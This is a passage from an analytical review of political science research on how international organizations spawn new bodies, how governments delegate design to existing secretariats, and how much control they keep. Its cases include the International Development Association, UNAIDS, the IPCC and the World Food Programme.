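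The Council can use this power only with nine votes, no veto from a permanent member, and a finding that peace is under threat, so no permanent member is likely to face a body of this kind against its will. Smaller countries lack this protection. Rwanda, a member of the Council in 1994, asked for a tribunal after that year's genocide but objected to its terms and voted against it. The Council created it anyway, by 13 votes to one, with China abstaining.

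### Why members add a body and leave the parent alone

All these methods leave the parent's founding treaty unchanged. The political scientist Andrew Lugg argues in *Recontracting Global Governance* that this is a large part of their appeal. As an organization admits new members, and as power and opinion shift among the old ones, more governments become dissatisfied with the original bargain. The governments that the old rules favour can usually block reform, but a linked organization lets the dissatisfied ones change part of the bargain without reopening the rest.

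The rules on amendment make this plausible. An amendment to the UN Charter needs the votes of two-thirds of the Assembly's members and then ratification by two-thirds of all UN members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. Governments have amended the Charter only three times, mainly to enlarge the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council. An amendment to the World Bank's articles needs three-fifths of the members, holding 85 percent of the votes. The voting requirement was 80 percent until the American share fell below 20 percent, when members raised it at American insistence. The United States now has about 16 percent of the votes, so it can still block any amendment alone.

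Compared with this, a linked organization is easy to create, and its designers can give the discontented members more seats. Lugg adds that the new organization protects its parent from reforms that could destabilize it, so governments content with the old rules may also accept the arrangement. A linked organization also takes less time and money to set up than a fully separate one. Trade negotiations can take years, and the headquarters of the International Renewable Energy Agency in Abu Dhabi reportedly cost more than $200 million.

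Lugg tested the argument on the 1,200 linked organizations in his dataset. He measured how unevenly members share power with an index that economists use for market concentration, which adds up the square of each member's share:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

With four equal members, the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one of the four has 70 percent of the power and the others have 10 percent each, it rises to 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.52. Using statistical models, Lugg found that changes in membership, in the distribution of power and in members' preferences led to the creation of more linked organizations. The result also appears in a subset of larger and more important parent organizations, so it does not depend only on minor ones.

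This is good evidence that new bodies follow changes among the members, but weaker evidence of why. Much of the growth in membership came with decolonization, when governments were also giving international organizations many new tasks. A statistical model can only partly separate the effects of the two. Lugg's case studies are important because they show what governments wanted at the time.

### The International Development Association and the UN Environment Programme

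In the 1950s the World Bank lent money raised on bond markets, at rates the poorest countries could not afford. Developing countries wanted the UN, where they had one vote each, to create a fund for cheap loans and grants, to be called SUNFED. The United States and other rich countries did not want to finance a fund they could not control. In 1959 the Bank's governors instead took up an American proposal for an affiliate of the Bank, and the executive directors drafted its articles of agreement. The affiliate, the International Development Association, opened in 1960 and offered interest-free 50-year loans.

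The outcome fits Lugg's theory well. The poorer countries gained a new source of money by threatening to go elsewhere, while the rich countries kept that money in an institution with weighted voting. Each founding member received 500 basic votes, compared with 250 in the Bank, which helped small countries a little. The Bank's own finances stayed separate, so soft loans could not alarm its bondholders.

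The claim that linked organizations are easy to create fits this case less well, because governments had to accept the association's treaty one by one and national legislatures had to approve the money. However, the association's articles could take effect once governments holding 65 percent of the subscriptions had accepted them, whereas amending the Bank's articles then took 80 percent of the votes.

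The UN Environment Programme followed twelve years later. By then decolonization had helped to raise UN membership from 51 to 132. Many developing countries suspected that rich countries would use concern for the environment as an excuse to limit poorer countries' growth. Sweden had suggested the UN's environment conference, held in Stockholm in 1972. The United States and Britain proposed a governing council of 32 states to oversee the UN's environmental work. The General Assembly settled on 58 and gave 39 of the seats to Africa, Asia and Latin America. It also put the headquarters in Nairobi, making the programme the first global UN body based in a developing country.

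The Assembly did all this by ordinary resolutions. In 2012 it opened the governing council to all UN members, and soon afterwards renamed it the UN Environment Assembly. The Security Council, by contrast, has had 15 seats since 1965 because changing the number requires a Charter amendment. The programme's history supports Lugg's account of how poorer countries used their numbers to shape a new body, but gives less support to the idea that they set out to create one, since the initiative came mainly from rich countries.

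### Member governments and staff as explanations

Lugg's account adds reasons for the timing and location of new bodies to explanations that centre on staff, such as Johnson's. Officials may always want more programmes, so their ambition cannot easily explain why new bodies appear when membership changes. A government that has lost an argument inside an organization also has reason to create the new body within that organization, because it already has a vote there and can avoid a separate round of ratifications.

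Accounts conflict over who starts the process. Lugg argues that discontented governments demand a new body and other governments accept it as a compromise. In a statistical study, the UN Development Programme would look like a response to demands from new members, but UN officials had encouraged those demands. It is also unclear whether governments or officials initiated the environment programme. Maurice Strong, the Canadian who ran the secretariat of the Stockholm conference, worked on plans for the new body beforehand and became its first director.

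The development association suggests the opposite. Eugene Black, the Bank's president, later described it as an idea meant to head off the UN fund, which suggests that the Bank's leadership was reacting to pressure from governments. An organization with a large, ambitious staff and a stable membership would be a better test than any of these cases. If it kept creating new bodies, staff would be the more likely cause, but if it created few until its membership changed, Lugg's explanation would be stronger.

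The Latin American commission does not fully fit either account. Chile was a weak state that used its vote to get something the great powers did not want, as Lugg would expect. But Chile had belonged to the UN from the beginning, and the UN's membership had barely changed by 1948.

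## Why governments let existing staff design the new body

Governments often leave much of the work of writing a new organization's rules to people who already work for another one, whether discontented governments or ambitious officials started the process. This is puzzling when those people dislike the idea, as they may well do if the new body will compete with their own for money and tasks. Studies of delegation usually predict that the more governments and staff disagree, the less freedom governments will allow. Johnson and Urpelainen argue in *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* that governments sometimes give reluctant staff more freedom, because they need knowledge that only the staff have.

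### The choices governments face

Johnson and Urpelainen use a principal-agent model, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more and wants something different. Here the principal is a leading government, or a group of governments strong enough to go ahead despite others' objections, and the agent is the secretariat of an existing organization. The model starts with a new problem, such as an epidemic, that no existing organization can handle well. An organization may have useful knowledge and still be the wrong place for the work, for example because a few members can block its decisions or because the knowledge is spread over several organizations.

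Governments can then do nothing, design a new organization alone, or delegate the design to existing staff. If they delegate, they also decide how much design discretion to give, meaning how far the staff may depart from what governments would have chosen. The staff then decide whether to work seriously on the design.

Governments that design a new organization without help from existing international staff keep full control, but the organization may not work, because national officials have seldom run an international secretariat. The risk is greater when the problem is new or technical. It was small for Russia, Ukraine and Belarus when they founded the Commonwealth of Independent States in 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up. They had long dealt with one another and mainly wanted a forum. On a highly technical matter, governments that cannot agree with the staff would probably leave things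 as they are.

Johnson and Urpelainen assume that staff would rather take part in the design than stay out of it, because the new organization will start work with or without them. But serious design work takes staff away from their own tasks, and the new organization may later take over some of those tasks permanently. Staff who see little benefit can attend the meetings and contribute almost nothing, and the result will be no better than if governments had designed the organization alone. Johnson and Urpelainen think deliberate sabotage is less likely, because it also takes effort and could get the staff excluded from later negotiations.

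Governments could motivate staff with threats or with rewards such as promotions. Where those are weak, governments can instead give staff discretion over the new organization's design, because staff who can shape it to suit themselves have a reason to make it work.

### Staff who want less change and staff who want more

How much discretion governments need to offer depends on what the staff want. Johnson and Urpelainen call staff "conservative" if they want some change, but less than governments do, and "revisionist" if they want more. If the staff want change in the opposite direction from governments, no design can please both sides, so delegation is impossible.

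Revisionist staff need no extra reward, because they want the new organization more than the governments do. Governments can therefore limit the discretion of these staff without worrying that they will stop working. Conservative staff are also easy to recruit if the work takes little effort, as it did for the OECD officials who helped design the International Energy Agency. In both situations, governments give staff less discretion as disagreement between them grows, which is the usual prediction.

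The exception is conservative staff who find the work burdensome. They don't mind the present situation much, so they can choose to do nothing. The closer their preferences are to the present situation, the more governments have to offer them.

### A worked example

The numbers that follow are an illustration and not data. Suppose that all possible designs lie on a line, with the present situation at 0 and the governments' ideal at 10. Staff lose one point for every unit between the outcome and their own ideal, and making an effort costs them 3 points. If their ideal is 6, they lose 6 points when nothing changes. Helping to build an organization at 9 costs them 3 points in distance and 3 in effort, which is also 6, so 9 is as far as they will go. Staff with an ideal of *s* will work for an outcome *x* only if

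|x − s| + 3 ≤ s

The furthest outcome they will accept is therefore 2*s* − 3.

| Staff's ideal | Their loss if nothing changes | Furthest outcome they will work for | Result | What governments give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 13 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | none | 0 | no bargain |

Governments get exactly what they want from staff whose ideal is 8. The further the staff's ideal is from the governments' own, the more governments have to give up. If the staff's ideal is 4, governments get only half of the change they wanted, which is still better for them than nothing. Staff whose ideal is 2 would lose less from doing nothing than from the effort alone, so no offer will persuade them.

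The full model, in the article's appendix, differs in two ways. It counts losses as squared distances, so a miss of 4 hurts four times as much as a miss of 2. It also adds uncertainty. Governments that design alone aim at their ideal but may miss it by any amount up to *R* in either direction. Staff who make the effort learn how large the error would be and can correct for it, but only by an amount up to *d*, the discretion governments have given them. More discretion allows staff to correct larger errors, but also to pull the result towards their own ideal. If governments could count on the staff's effort, their best choice would be

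d = R − g

where *g* is the gap between the two ideals. This is the usual prediction that governments give less freedom to staff who disagree with them more.

The result changes once staff can refuse to work. In the next table, the present situation is still at 0 and the governments' ideal is still at 10. *R* is 12, and staff lose 20 points on the squared scale if they make the effort.

| Staff's ideal | Gap | Discretion if effort were certain | Discretion governments give |
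|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | no bargain |

Staff whose ideal is 5 lose 25 points if nothing changes. With a discretion of 7 they would expect to lose about 14 points from the outcome and 20 from the effort, so they would refuse. Governments have to offer 9.9 before the staff will work. Even then governments expect to lose only about 19 points, compared with 48 if they design alone and 100 if they do nothing. (The appendix gives the expected loss from designing alone as *R*³/4, but this looks like a slip, because its formula for delegation gives *R*²/3 when discretion is zero, which is 48 here.)

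In the full model, discretion first falls as disagreement between governments and staff grows, then rises, and then delegation breaks down. The simpler example shows only the rise because it leaves out uncertainty. The claim that governments give more freedom to staff who disagree with them therefore holds only when staff disagree too much for governments to trust them, but not so much that governments cannot recruit them.

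The appendix also gives results under other assumptions. If two secretariats have the same knowledge, governments choose the friendlier one and the staff's bargaining power shrinks. If governments need several secretariats at once, the one most attached to the status quo determines how much discretion they all get. If governments can copy an existing organization, they face less uncertainty and need staff less. If the staff make the proposal and governments can only accept it or keep the status quo, the staff get their ideal outcome.

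That last variant matters because the main model assumes that governments already want a new organization, whereas UN officials helped create the demand for the UN Development Programme.

### Six agencies and one AIDS programme

Johnson and Urpelainen's main case is UNAIDS, which began work in 1996 and which the UN now plans to close. WHO had set up its own AIDS programme in 1986, when few governments had the knowledge or the will to deal with the disease. In 1987 it raised $37 million beyond its regular budget. Five other bodies then started programmes in their own fields: the UN's children's fund (UNICEF), development programme (UNDP), population fund (UNFPA) and educational and cultural agency (UNESCO), and the World Bank.

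By 1993 the main donors wanted a single programme. Several were in recession, and the new democracies of eastern Europe were also asking for aid. The six agencies accepted that their work overlapped but opposed a merger because it would take up their time and they would lose their programmes. An American diplomat compared changing their minds to "trying to turn around the Queen Mary." Donors threatened to stop funding the separate programmes. Johnson and Urpelainen consider the threat hollow, because any new programme would need the agencies' expertise and local contacts, and no single agency could replace the others.

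Governments let existing UN agencies write the plan for the joint UN programme on HIV/AIDS. In May 1993 WHO's assembly of member governments asked its director-general to study a joint programme with the other agencies and develop options for it. The UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) supported the request in *Resolution 1993/51* (1993). A working group of the six agencies prepared the proposals, according to UNDP's *The proposed joint and co-sponsored United Nations programme on HIV/AIDS* (1994), and WHO's executive board recommended the group's agreed version. In July 1994 ECOSOC's *Joint and co-sponsored United Nations programme on human immunodeficiency virus/acquired immunodeficiency syndrome* (1994) endorsed the programme and asked for it to be running by January 1996.

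The plan protected the agencies by letting each one continue to run AIDS projects with its usual partners and in its own area of expertise, while a new secretariat would take over strategy, policy and technical guidance. UNDP supported the joint programme in a report to its board, and in the same report asked for permission to recruit its own AIDS officers for its country offices.

The agencies also gained a formal role in running the programme. Their memorandum of understanding, reproduced in the United Nations' *Report of the Executive Director* (1996), gives them their own committee, which reviews the work plan and budget before the governing board does. The UN Secretary-General appoints the director, but only on a recommendation that all the agencies support. The first director, Peter Piot, came from WHO, which Johnson and Urpelainen see as a concession to the agency with the most to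 lose. Each agency has a permanent seat on the board, while government seats rotate. Five representatives of non-governmental organizations also have seats, the first such arrangement on a UN governing board.

Some of those involved admitted that governments had given way. A Swedish diplomat called the arrangement a compromise, and a senior Dutch official complained that the agencies' staff were "too powerful." Both were recalling events from more than a decade earlier, in a history that UNAIDS published in 2008, but donor officials are unlikely to exaggerate their own defeat.

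The official record shows that governments kept more control over the design than Johnson and Urpelainen's account suggests. According to the United Nations report, ECOSOC was responsible for deciding the composition of the UNAIDS board. In May 1995 it fixed the number of seats at 22 and divided them among the regions, with seven for western and similar countries and five each for Africa and Asia. It also decided that the six agencies and five non-governmental organizations would attend, but only the 22 governments are voting members. By one account, the agencies had first wanted to choose the board themselves and have it decide on all spending and hiring, but they didn't get this. The board still has 22 governments and five non-governmental representatives, according to UNAIDS, although the number of participating UN organizations has grown from six to eleven.

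The case fits the central idea well because the agencies still received a large part in the design, although they disagreed with the donors and the work was a burden to them. Governments needed all six agencies, so the version of the idea with several indispensable secretariats fits best. It implies that everyone had to concede more because of the most reluctant agency.

The case also fits the basic model less well because, in that model, the existing arrangement continues if staff refuse to work. If the agencies had believed this in 1993, and had really preferred six programmes to any merger, they would have refused, like the staff whose ideal is 2 in the first example. Johnson and Urpelainen write that the agencies took part because they saw that the donors were determined to end the existing arrangement. That corresponds to another variant in the appendix, in which governments act alone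 if staff refuse, which makes refusal much less attractive. Although the donors could not design the programme without the agencies, they could prevent them from continuing as before, so their pressure probably mattered more than the word "hollow" implies.

UN assemblies also routinely ask secretariats to study an idea and suggest options, whether or not the staff are reluctant. Some of the agencies' influence may have come from this routine rather than from a bargain.

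### The Caribbean Environment Program

The staff of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) wanted more change than the most powerful government did, so Johnson and Urpelainen use them as their revisionist case. In the 1970s UNEP had brought Arab states and Israel into an agreement on pollution in the Mediterranean, and its staff wanted similar arrangements for every sea. In 1979 they drew attention to oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico and untreated sewage in the Caribbean. Developing countries in the region asked the staff for help, and UNEP drafted an action plan with more than 60 projects. Experts from the region revised it, and 23 of the 27 states concerned adopted it in early 1981.

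The United States, which paid about a third of UNEP's $40 million budget, agreed that the region needed a programme but distrusted UNEP's ambitions and disliked how easily UNEP worked with Cuba. Soon after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, the White House budget office proposed ending the contribution entirely. James Buckley, an under-secretary of state, explained that UNEP had gone beyond the role governments had given it, which was to act as a catalyst. The United States eventually reduced its contribution but did not end it.

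UNEP's staff stayed in the negotiations with less money and influence, while American and other officials checked their suggestions closely. The 1983 convention left out the specific targets and standards that UNEP had wanted, but Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's head, still welcomed it as a long stride in the right direction. The staff wanted the programme so much that they kept working after governments had cut back their freedom, as Johnson and Urpelainen would expect of revisionist staff.

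Buckley's explanation is good evidence that the cuts were partly meant to restrain UNEP, but they were also part of a general reduction in spending. The vague text may have had other causes too, since environmental conventions often leave precise targets to later agreements. The case also shows the weakness of treating governments as a single principal. The developing countries had invited UNEP in and adopted its plan, while the government that paid most wanted to hold it back. UNEP's discretion shrank because of who controlled the money, even though the average wishes of the governments had not changed.

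### The test on 180 organizations

Johnson and Urpelainen statistically tested a simpler part of the argument, that governments involve existing staff more when a new organization needs more expertise. They used the random sample of 180 organizations and the three levels of staff involvement described earlier. They did not try to measure preferences and costs across many organizations, because both depend on the details of each case.

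To measure the need for expertise, they searched each organization's name and two parts of its Yearbook entry for certain words. They classed an organization as highly technical if they found words such as "data", "research", "satellite" or "statistics". Words such as "forum", "minister", "parliament" or "officials" marked it as a forum with little need for expertise. They placed all other organizations in between.

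| Need for expertise | Organizations | Governments alone | Staff in support | Substantial staff input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (forums) | 39 | 64% | 33% | 3% |
| Average | 102 | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| High | 39 | 23% | 56% | 21% |

Governments acting alone designed 64 percent of the forums but only 23 percent of the highly technical organizations. The correlation between the need for expertise and the depth of staff involvement is 0.27, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

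Such a correlation could have other causes. For instance, older organizations might be less technical and also have had fewer existing staff to draw on. Johnson and Urpelainen therefore used matching, which compares only organizations of similar age and subject. They scored expertise from 0 to 2. Organizations with any staff involvement scored an average of 0.39 points higher than those that governments designed alone before matching, and 0.45 points higher after it. Organizations with substantial staff input scored 0.25 points higher than all the others before matching but only 0.16 points higher after it, a difference that is significant only at the 10 percent level. The evidence therefore links expertise more strongly to whether staff take part than to how much freedom they get.

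Most of the relationship between expertise and staff involvement comes from the forums. Staff had substantial input in 21 percent of the highly technical organizations and 25 percent of the average ones. Governments designed 23 percent of the highly technical organizations alone and 30 percent of the average ones, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of this size. Among the 141 organizations that are not forums, the published counts give a correlation of only 0.02. The data clearly show that governments tend to set up their own forums without help, but not that staff involvement rises with expertise among organizations that do more than hold meetings.

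The keyword search may partly explain this result, because it is a crude measure of the need for expertise and its mistakes would tend to hide a real relationship. It puts the NATO command that operates radar aircraft in the group with the least need for expertise, along with the Niger Basin Authority, which manages a river system in West Africa. It classes the Internet Governance Forum, which exists for discussion, as highly technical. However, other researchers can repeat the search exactly, and it leaves coders no room to favour their own theory.

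Johnson and Urpelainen present these results as a first check and do not claim cause and effect. Johnson's *Looking beyond States* (2013) uses statistical models with more variables and finds that staff are more likely to take part when governments need expertise and when the subject is far from national security. The result for expertise is somewhat fragile because, according to a note, it is statistically significant more often in one type of model than in another.

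No one has yet statistically tested the most original claim, that governments give more discretion to reluctant staff as disagreement grows. It rests on the model, which shows that such behaviour can be rational, and on the case of UNAIDS, which suggests that it happened at least once.

### When governments keep the design to themselves

Johnson says in *The Making of Global Governance* that the argument about staff influence may not hold in two cases. The first is "high politics", meaning matters that directly affect a state's security or survival, where governments create few strong organizations and prefer to design them alone. The second is when governments have enough money and technical knowledge and can act together without great difficulty. In the model, such governments face little uncertainty, so they have little reason to give staff discretion in exchange for help.

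Johnson argues that these conditions exclude only a small part of the field. In the sample, 13 percent of organizations deal with high politics, and only about another 5 percent began with a focus on developed countries alone, which Johnson uses as a rough sign of a capable group. Together these are at most about 32 of the 180 organizations. But governments designed 65 alone, so even if those included all 32, about half of the 65 would need another explanation. Some date from before 1945, and others are forums that needed no expert design. A group of poorer countries that know each other well may also be cohesive enough to manage without help.

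The conditions are tendencies rather than firm rules. Johnson counts energy as high politics, and rich industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency, but OECD staff still helped design it.

The Financial Action Task Force on money laundering is the clearest case of governments designing a new body without existing staff. American officials led the negotiations, and the task was largely to persuade other countries to adopt rules similar to those the US Treasury had already developed for banks at home. Because the negotiators had this template, they needed little of what the staff of Interpol and the IMF knew. Daugirdas and Linos discuss the task force as one of the networks that governments set up as quicker alternatives to formal organizations. Many of these networks later took on features of formal organizations.

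Johnson found that the task force's founders gave themselves strong formal means of controlling it, even though its secretariat sits at the OECD.

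## Whether governments lose control of the new body

Governments tend to keep firm control of a new body when they design it without staff from existing international organizations, as they did with the money-laundering task force. Johnson argues in *The Making of Global Governance* that when such staff help design a body, they insulate it from governments by weakening the tools governments use to steer, monitor or reverse what it does.

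Scholars had usually explained insulation in two other ways. Governments may choose it, for instance by accepting majority votes so that decisions come faster, or an organization's staff may build it up over the years, for instance by finding donors other than governments. Johnson adds that staff of an older organization can build insulation into a newer one before it has any staff.

Staff want secure jobs, respect for their organizations and progress on policies they care about, and interference by governments threatens all of these. Johnson thinks they therefore benefit when the other organizations in their family also have some protection from it. Staff are best able to provide that protection when their own organization is moderately insulated from governments, because tight control leaves them no room to act and very loose control gives them little reason to. They also need allies, such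 as staff of other organizations or campaigners who can press governments at home.

### Four measures of government control

Johnson measured control in four ways, using the random sample of 180 organizations.

| Measure | What governments can do with it | What weaker control looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance of funding | Withhold money to force a change | Other organizations, charities or companies also pay |
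| Oversight meetings | Question the staff and give instructions | Long gaps between meetings |
| Veto power | Stop a decision with one vote | Majority voting |
| Monopoly of delegates' seats | Keep representation in the hands of officials | Scientists, campaigners or businesses also sit as delegates |

The more existing staff had shaped a design, the weaker these controls generally were. Busby reports from the book that governments are 46 percentage points less likely to hold oversight meetings at least once a year if staff designed the organization with little or no input from governments. *The Agency of Multilateral Organizations* (Johnson 2016), a post written after the book, reports that offspring are also less likely to give governments vetoes and other formal controls.

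A drop of 46 points could mean, for example, that 86 percent of the organizations designed by governments alone have yearly oversight meetings, compared with 40 percent of those designed by staff. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap this large. With 65 organizations designed by governments alone and 34 with substantial staff input, the margin of error on the difference at those percentages is about 19 points either way. Even if staff had almost sole control of the design in only 15 cases, the margin would be about 26 points.

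The figure compares only the two ends of the scale. For most of the new bodies, staff of existing organizations only supported negotiations between governments, so the typical effect of their involvement must be smaller.

A harder problem is that staff do not take part at random. Governments tend to keep them out of security matters, as Johnson showed in *Looking beyond States*, and may pay less attention to other subjects. If so, they would hold fewer meetings on those subjects whoever wrote the rules. Johnson tried to correct for this by comparing similar organizations and by using models that account for the conditions that bring staff in. According to the 2016 post, the pattern held up in tests of two rival explanations, that governments cared less about these organizations or could not easily have controlled them. But these methods can correct only for recorded differences, and nobody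 recorded how much each government cared about each new organization.

### How the climate panel began

Climate change offers a closer comparison, because staff of the same two organizations helped create two bodies on the subject within about three years. In October 1985 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the International Council for Science held a conference in Villach, Austria, where scientists concluded that greenhouse gases could warm the world more in the next century than at any time in human history. UNEP's staff wanted a new international institution to deal with the problem. The United States, the Soviet Union and many other governments opposed this and wanted their own national agencies to do any study of climate change.

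UNEP and WMO officials lobbied the American government directly, then went ahead without governments and launched the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, a small group of experts whom governments had not chosen and could not instruct. Johnson argues in *The Making of Global Governance* that governments could still ignore the group or replace it with something they liked better, but its creation meant they could no longer keep the subject off the international agenda.

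The Reagan administration, which had cut back the Environmental Protection Agency, was an unlikely sponsor of a climate organization. Yet by 1987 it had prepared its own proposal for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which governments would be the members. Other governments took no part in the administration's deliberations but quickly approved the plan. In Johnson's view, the administration would rather have had no international body, but it preferred a panel of governments to a group of independent scientists.

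American officials then had to bargain with the staff of UNEP and WMO over the design. The officials wanted tight government control. The staff wanted protection from it and, according to Johnson's *An Abdication of Global Governance?*, insisted on a central role for scientists. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, was a forceful negotiator. One senior colleague described him as someone who would lock government officials in a room and tell them at four in the morning that they could not leave without an agreement.

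The resulting panel was a compromise. WMO and UNEP jointly created it in 1988, and it first met in Geneva that November, with the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin as chair. Governments were its members, and scientists wrote its reports. An American official led the working group on policy responses, the most politically sensitive of the panel's three working groups.

The advisory group and the panel dealt with the same subject, in the same years, with the same two secretariats. The main difference was how far the staff controlled the design, and the advisory group, which staff designed without governments, was much more insulated from government control. This supports Johnson's argument better than a comparison between bodies as different as a fisheries commission and an AIDS programme would. But insulation did little to help the advisory group, which had little money and little influence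 on governments and faded away once the panel existed.

Johnson's explanation of the American change of mind is plausible but incomplete. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department were more willing to act internationally than the Energy Department, which doubted the science. All of them could accept a panel that would assess the evidence without committing anyone to a policy. The staff's advisory group made such a panel more attractive, but the disagreement among the agencies could have led to a similar proposal a few years later even without the group.

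### Shared funding and the contest over the chair

The United States often puts pressure on an organization by withholding its contribution. This works less well with the IPCC, because its parent organizations, UNEP and WMO, provide part of its money. To reduce that part too, the United States would have to cut its payments to WMO, whose weather data American forecasters use every day.

Shared funding makes it harder for any one government to pressure the panel, but the panel still depends on governments' money. Governments fund UNEP and WMO, and the panel also relies on voluntary contributions from individual governments.

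Scientists soon gained more influence within the panel. About five years after it began, Bolin replaced government officials with scientists in all the working groups, including the one the Americans led. During Bill Clinton's presidency, the American government was friendly to the scientists, but they still refused when its delegates wanted to report only the upper half of the range of predicted warming.

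In 2002 George W. Bush's administration tried to change the panel's direction by replacing its chair. The chair, Robert Watson, was an American eligible for a second term. Fossil fuel lobbyists and others with access to the White House complained that he had not softened the panel's reports, but Watson did not consider that part of his job. The administration refused to nominate him and backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian economist. Other countries kept Watson in the race, which led to the panel's first contested election for chair. American diplomats campaigned abroad against Watson, and Pachauri won by 76 votes to 49.

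Johnson counts the campaign as a failure for the United States because it used up time and political capital without changing the reports. Pachauri said he was no "toady" of the United States and immediately criticized its environmental policies. The next major assessment, in 2007, called the warming of the climate "unequivocal."

The United States had more influence in the contest than this reading suggests. It succeeded in removing a chair it opposed. It probably needed the support of developing countries, many of which were glad to have a chair from one of their own number, but a government that depends on other countries' votes still has some control. The United States could not control the text of the assessments, because the chair does not write them and the hundreds of scientists who do had no reason to change their conclusions.

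### The control that governments kept over the panel

On some of Johnson's measures, governments control the IPCC quite closely. The full panel meets at least once a year, and only governments can vote. Their delegates also approve each report's summary for policymakers line by line. Busby points out that they have no similar say over the much longer reports themselves.

Members try to approve each summary by consensus. If they cannot agree, the rules let a dissenting government have its view recorded, so no government has a formal veto. In practice, delegates usually keep negotiating until nobody objects, which often means removing the disputed sentence or figure. At a meeting in Berlin in April 2014, governments removed figures showing emissions by groups of countries, which some feared would affect negotiations over who should cut the most. The same information stayed in the full report.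 Governments therefore have the most control over the part that ministers and journalists read, and the least over the scientific findings.

A government can also leave the IPCC. In February 2025 the Trump administration kept American officials away from a panel meeting in Hangzhou, China, and NASA ended its contract for the staff supporting the working group on reducing emissions. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, including the IPCC. Because the panel has no founding treaty, leaving mostly means that a government stops attending and paying, and it can return just as easily.

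Withdrawal deprives the panel of money and expertise, but it does not let the United States direct the panel's work. The other members went on preparing the next assessment, and American scientists could still contribute because universities and scientific societies with observer status can nominate authors. The January order did not include WMO, so the United States remained a member of one of the panel's parent organizations, but it had given up its say over the wording of the summaries, which was its strongest control over the panel.

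### When governments want insulation

Governments sometimes give up control on purpose, and this could produce the same correlation between staff involvement and insulation. A scientific report persuades other countries only if they believe the government paying for it did not write the conclusions. Governments that want a persuasive report therefore have reason to leave the writing to independent experts and to ask existing staff to help organize it. The desire for a persuasive report would then explain both the staff's involvement and the weak controls.

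The International Energy Agency is an example of this. Its parent, the OECD, decides by unanimity, while the agency can make many of its decisions by majority vote. Johnson uses the contrast to show that staff do not simply copy their own organization's rules into a new one. But the agency's members also had a strong reason to want majority voting, since a veto would have let any one of them break the promise to share oil just when it became expensive. Under their treaty, sharing goes ahead in a serious shortage unless a large majority votes to stop it. OECD staff helped negotiate these rules, but governments would probably have wanted similar ones without their help.

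Johnson accepts that governments may choose insulation to gain credibility. *The Making of Global Governance* adds that such insulation is hard to undo, because protection that governments could easily remove would not be credible. An organization can also use protection given for one task when it takes up others, including some that governments would have preferred to supervise closely. Governments may therefore choose insulation deliberately and still lose control later.

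An organization's size may also explain the missing vetoes. Hooghe and Marks (2014) distinguish delegation, which means handing tasks to others, from pooling, which means giving up the national veto in joint decisions. They compared international organizations and found that those with many members tend to have more of both, while those with a wide range of tasks delegate more but pool less. Unanimity becomes impractical as membership grows. Organizations created by the UN are often open to nearly every country, so some of them would probably lack vetoes even if governments had written all the rules themselves.

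The best test of whether staff cause the insulation is an organization that powerful governments did not want, and Johnson describes several. In the late 1940s the staff of the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) proposed a World Food Board to manage world food supplies. Governments rejected it, but the staff kept campaigning. They successfully lobbied to move their headquarters from Washington to Rome, away from American officials, and looked for allies in the rest of the UN and among private groups. Johnson argues that when governments finally asked the FAO for a proposal, they were approving a plan its staff had promoted for more than a decade.

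The World Food Programme is unusually protected from government control because a board drawn from some of its members oversees it, and the full membership never meets to do so.

The programme's later history shows that formal rules can understate governments' control. Its board of 36 governments meets several times a year, and it is funded entirely by voluntary contributions, with the United States usually giving the most. All six executive directors who took office between 1992 and 2023 were American. Johnson counted only formal controls in the statistical analysis and left informal ones to later research. The programme looks insulated from governments on those formal measures, but few people who work there would say that Washington has lost control of it.

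Governments as a group may also gain when each of them has less control. In *Beyond Institutional Design*, Lall analyses what he describes as the first quantitative data on the performance of international organizations. He argues that these organizations perform poorly mainly because states use them to pursue narrow national interests, and less because staff misbehave. Organizations that can set policy with more freedom from governments should therefore perform better. If governments know this, they may sensibly accept limits on themselves in return for limits on the others.

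### The reviewers' exchange

The journal *International Politics Reviews* published a discussion of the book in 2015 among Joshua Busby, Tanisha Fazal, Alexandru Grigorescu and Johnson. Fazal welcomed the book as evidence that governments control the daily work of international organizations much less than scholars usually assume. She also wrote that existing international organizations create the great majority of new ones, a stronger claim than Johnson's data on staff involvement support.

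Busby found the idea of "losing control" unpersuasive. Governments can still withhold money from an organization, use another one instead, or change its managers and rules. He thought they do not bother until an issue becomes important enough.

Busby's main example was the secretariat of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty under which governments negotiate emission cuts. Frank Biermann and Bernd Siebenhüner had compared nine international environmental bureaucracies and found that this one had the least freedom to act, which they called a "straitjacket." Busby argued that the IPCC gives scientific advice, while governments make the decisions under the convention and keep control there.

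The convention's history partly supports Johnson too. In 1990 governments placed the negotiations under the UN General Assembly instead of leaving them with UNEP and WMO, so the two secretariats that had shaped the panel had much less influence over the treaty. Governments kept control of the design and got a tightly controlled secretariat, as Johnson would predict. But they did so even though climate change was not a security issue, which supports Busby's point that dividing subjects into "high" and "low" politics does not show where staff will have influence.

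Busby's second example was the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Peter Piot, the head of UNAIDS, and Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, had helped to create it, and its board gives charities, companies and developing countries an even larger role than the UNAIDS board does. By Johnson's reasoning, it should be well protected from government control. In 2011, however, the fund's own audits found that some recipients had diverted modest amounts of money. Under pressure from the United States, the board created the post of general manager to run the fund, over the objections of its director, Michel Kazatchkine, who resigned in 2012. Mark Dybul, who had run the American government's AIDS programme, took over the next year.

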